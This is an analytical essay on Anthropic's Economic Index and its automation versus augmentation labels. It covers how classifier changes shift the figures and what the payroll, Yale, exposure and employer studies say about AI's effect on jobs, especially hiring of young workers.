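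People with higher automation shares thought AI could already do more of their work, and expected it to do even more in a year. They were also more optimistic about its effect on all six aspects of their jobs that Anthropic asked about, including pay, job security and meaning. The association was strongest for pay and the ability to find a new job. People who delegated more were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say that they learned more with it. Anthropic cautions that these answers are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skills.

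Roughly 30% of respondents were in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to answer, and the minimum of five sessions excluded infrequent users. Anyone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude was unlikely to take part.

Enthusiasm could also explain the result, since people who like AI may both hand it more work and expect more good from it. Anthropic tested this by controlling for how long people had used Claude.ai, as a proxy for enthusiasm, and the estimates barely changed. This is a weak test because in February longer-standing users delegated less than newer ones. If they were the enthusiasts, enthusiasm would have made delegators look less optimistic. Asking people directly about their attitudes to AI before they started using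 Claude would provide a better control.

Each person's automation share is also imprecise. For someone who delegates half of the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 sessions (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) and 22 points with five. Random error usually weakens a correlation, so it is unlikely to have created this one. The bigger limitation is that respondents were predicting the next year, and their optimism is weak evidence of what will happen to their pay.

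### Changing definitions

Anthropic's description of the survey gives a new example of a feedback loop: a user asks Claude to edit an email and then says "make it more casual". By the first study's definitions, this is much closer to task iteration, because the user is refining the output rather than relaying results from outside. Classifying it as a feedback loop moves this kind of exchange from augmentation to automation.

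The example in a report can change without a change to the classifier's prompt, so the labels may not have changed. If they did, the effect could be large. Task iteration made up about a quarter of Claude.ai conversations in February, so relabelling one in five of those as feedback loops would raise the automation share by about 5 points, more than it fell between August and November.

The June report's main text gives no overall automation share to compare with earlier ones. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, compared the automation data from April and May with its own ratings of where technology could substitute for labour without also assisting workers. Activities with higher ratings had higher automation shares when all published combinations of country and activity counted equally, but the estimate became imprecise when the researchers weighted the combinations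 by Claude usage.

Anthropic had released no later wave by mid-November 2026, when its dashboard for the index still showed 26 June as the last update. *Working with AI* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November, is an interview study at 58 companies, not a new sample of conversations.

| Data period | Product | Classifier | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% (first published as 42.6%) | 56% (first published as 57.4%) |
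| 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Claude.ai | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43%, apparently without unlabelled conversations | 57%, on the same basis |
| 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 47% |
| August 2025 | API | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 12% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai, now with Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | API | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 75% | No figure in main text |
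| 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | Not named in main text | 44% | 53% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | API, with much Claude Code traffic | Not named in main text | Sharp fall, no figure in main text | Slight rise, no figure in main text |
| April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork; API | Not named in main text | No overall figure in main text | No overall figure in main text |

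## From usage data to jobs: inferences and objections

The automation share is calculated from counts of conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone lost a job or failed to get one. To study that, researchers have to combine Anthropic's data with employment records. The best-known attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, last revised August 2026).

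### Young workers and the automation ratio

They used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to follow employment in each occupation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The main sample includes only firms with five years of ADP records, so that changes in ADP's client list don't distort the trends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, began with 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million of the matched workers in November 2022.

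The economists group occupations by exposure, an independent rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could affect. They also use the Anthropic Economic Index to calculate each occupation's automation ratio and augmentation ratio, which are the shares of its Claude use that Anthropic labels automation and augmentation.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's (2026) summary of the August revision, reports no economy-wide job losses from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

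The 19% is a relative gap between more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which left the first group about 19% lower relative to the second (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left.

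The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Index data, people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complemented workers, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. The pattern is less clear in the dashboard, which uses newer Index data. Young workers did worse in occupations with high automation ratios, but the augmentation ratio had no clear relationship with their employment.

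This is odd, because ranking occupations by one ratio should nearly reverse the ranking by the other. The reversal would be exact if every conversation were either automation or augmentation. The two ratios can give different results only because Anthropic assigned some conversations to neither category. Those conversations can be a large share of the total for an individual task (a quarter for one task in the March 2025 data), so the result may depend partly on them.

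### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, object to the timing. In US unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and then levelled off, a change that tracked interest rates. When their regression allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, exposure had no significant additional effect after the launch. They also found in LinkedIn profiles that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts.

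Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. It also remained when they controlled for exposure to interest-rate increases and remote work, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Unemployment insurance data are also a poor measure of a fall in hiring, since graduates who never get a first job often can't claim benefits. The LinkedIn data do cover graduates, but the data on job starts end in December 2024, too early to test the recent widening.

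The Stanford economists themselves concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates widespread use of generative AI, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a February 2026 update, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and the dashboard attributes the earlier ones largely to causes other than AI. The timing objection therefore seems right about 2022 and 2023 but much weaker for the period since. The listed checks also concern the gap between more and less exposed occupations, so they lend less support to the separate claim that automation, as Anthropic defines it, causes the declines.

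In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale looked for effects across the whole US labour market, also using Anthropic's data. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the mix of occupations should shift away from those most at risk. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they report that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was widely used. Exposure, automation and augmentation had no clear relationship with employment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

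The Yale and Stanford results can both be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022. If about two-thirds of them were in the more exposed occupations, the same share as for workers of all ages, an 11% fall in that group's employment would remove only about 0.5% of all jobs in the sample. A study of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a change that small.

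### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic's own economists used the automation split in a new measure called observed exposure, which tracks how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI*). A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Automated use gets full weight, and augmentative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by how much of a worker's time each one takes.

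Observed use of Claude falls far short of what language models could do. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that language models could in theory handle 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find some suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Fortune (2026) reported that in July McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, still saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market.

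The half weight is assumed, not estimated. It implies that augmentation threatens a job half as much as automation does. In Autor's account, however, a complement makes the worker more valuable, so the weight would have to be zero or negative. But the weighting does make the measure fairly robust to changes of classifier. If the weights apply in proportion, a task with an automation share of 45% gets a weight of 0.45 + 0.55 / 2, or 0.725. Raising the share to 49%, as one change of classifier did for the August 2025 sample, increases the weight only to 0.745.

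### Claude's users are not the workforce

A bigger problem for observed exposure is that Claude's users don't represent the US workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares each occupational group's share of Claude conversations with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations but 3.4% of jobs, an over-representation of about nine times. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations but 8.8% of jobs. Collecting more conversations wouldn't correct the imbalance, because they would come from the same kinds of people.

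Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score modelled on Massenkoff and McCrory's. They kept the employment data and the regression the same and changed only the source of the conversations. With Anthropic's first consumer release, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest release, the fall was 0.22 points. Using API conversations instead of consumer ones reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

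They then reweighted the conversations to match the occupational mix of the workforce. This shrank the Anthropic estimate by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are closer to the workforce in occupational mix, shrank by 42% and remained significant. Reweighting also weakened by 45% the link that Massenkoff and McCrory had reported between exposure and official projections of slower job growth.

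The payroll study is less vulnerable because its automation ratio divides an occupation's automated use by that occupation's total use, so it doesn't matter if programmers as a group are over-represented. The ratio can still be biased if the programmers who use Claude do different tasks from those who don't, and Yin and Ogut's reweighting cannot correct for that. Usage data also exclude people who have already lost their jobs. Yin and Ogut conclude that such data capture augmentation among users better than substitution in the workforce.

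### A conversation is not a worker

Claude's users often don't belong to the occupation that Anthropic matches them to. One defence of the match is that a job can be at risk no matter who types the request. If restaurant owners write their own menus with Claude, menu copywriters lose work, so conversations by outsiders are the right evidence of that risk. But if the owners refine their menus over several turns, they raise the augmentation ratio assigned to copywriters, which could help explain why the dashboard shows no clear pattern for augmentation.

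Even when the user belongs to the occupation, the label describes a style of interaction, not whether Claude replaced anyone's labour. The payroll results are the best available evidence against this objection, since a label unrelated to labour demand would be unlikely to predict employment. But the connection may be indirect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers fared worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Such work is probably easier to delegate in a single message. The automation ratio could therefore reflect the type of knowledge a job requires, and how people phrase their requests might have no effect of its own.

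AI use that augments one worker can also displace another. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory how to count a model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company from Anthropic's customer interviews that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI. If those executives refined their queries over several turns, every conversation would count as augmentation.

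### From shares to volumes, and from volumes to jobs

The amount of automation can rise even as its share of conversations falls. On Claude.ai, automation fell from 49% to 45% of conversations between August and November 2025. If total use had grown by half over that period, the number of automated conversations would have risen by 38% (1.5 × 45 / 49 ≈ 1.38). The samples don't show how much use grew, because Anthropic drew a million conversations for each of the two reports.

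More use does not necessarily mean more useful output either. In an October 2026 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Engineers' code commits (saved changes to a program) rose fivefold in six months, but a commit may add a feature customers want or fix a mistake from an earlier one.

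Suppose, though, that the extra output is real. Its effect on employment still depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Take a translation agency where Claude cuts the labour needed per page by 20%. If labour is the only cost and competition passes the saving on, the price also falls by 20%. With a constant elasticity *e*, the number of pages sold is multiplied by 0.8^(−*e*), and employment by

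0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*) = 0.8^(1−*e*).

- If *e* is 0.5, sales rise by about 12% and employment falls by about 11%.
- If *e* is 1, sales rise by 25% and employment doesn't change.
- If *e* is 1.5, sales rise by about 40% and employment rises by about 12%.

The translators' conversations with Claude, and the labels they receive, could be the same in all three cases. The effect on employment also depends on labour's share of the agency's costs. If labour is only half of those costs, the price falls by 10%, and with an elasticity of 1.5 sales rise by only about 17%, so employment falls by about 6% instead of rising.

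### How OpenAI and Microsoft sort conversations

Other companies have classified their usage data differently. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by what the user wanted: information or advice (asking), a finished piece of work (doing), or neither (expressing). A request for a cover letter is "doing", and so is a follow-up request to make it shorter. Anthropic would label the conversation "directive" if it ended after the first request, but "task iteration" if it included the follow-up.

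For Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) recorded both the activity the user wanted help with and the activity the AI performed in each Copilot conversation. When someone asks about a drug's side effects, the user is gathering health information and the AI is providing it. Separating the two avoids the confusion in Anthropic's data between the person asking and the professional whose work Claude does. It still doesn't show whether the user would otherwise have paid a professional.

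### Anthropic asks employers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic turned to evidence from workplaces, starting with its own. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that in August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that between early 2025 and 2026 the junior share fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

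These figures are also shares, and Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, according to a Chinese report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. If technical staff had also tripled over the period, the number of junior technical employees would have doubled even though their share fell. However, there is more direct evidence that demand changed. Advertised openings for junior technical roles dropped sharply after December 2025, and in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

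Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so it may be an early indicator but is a poor guide to the average firm. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing as the company approached a possible stock market listing.

In November, Anthropic published its interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Neely writes that most of those hiring less were growing businesses that planned to manage without the extra employees they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. According to *AI Isn't Firing People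 Yet* (Faisal, 2026), many companies had also cut back on contractors, particularly offshore ones, and a smaller number had hired more people because of AI.

Anthropic chose the companies, all of them its customers, for variety rather than as a representative sample. Managers may also attribute a hiring freeze to AI when they would have imposed it anyway to save money. But the interviews fit the payroll study, in which the gap also came from reduced hiring. They help explain why unemployment figures and layoff counts have shown little effect. Leaving a vacancy unfilled doesn't add anyone to the unemployment register, and US statistics don't include contractors abroad.

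At the Harvard forum, McCrory said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards augmenting workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, as The Harvard Crimson reported. The automation share would be a poor measure of whether such an effort had succeeded. Anthropic could lower the share by making Claude ask for the user's preferences before each draft, which would turn many directive conversations into task iteration without changing how many people users' employers hire.
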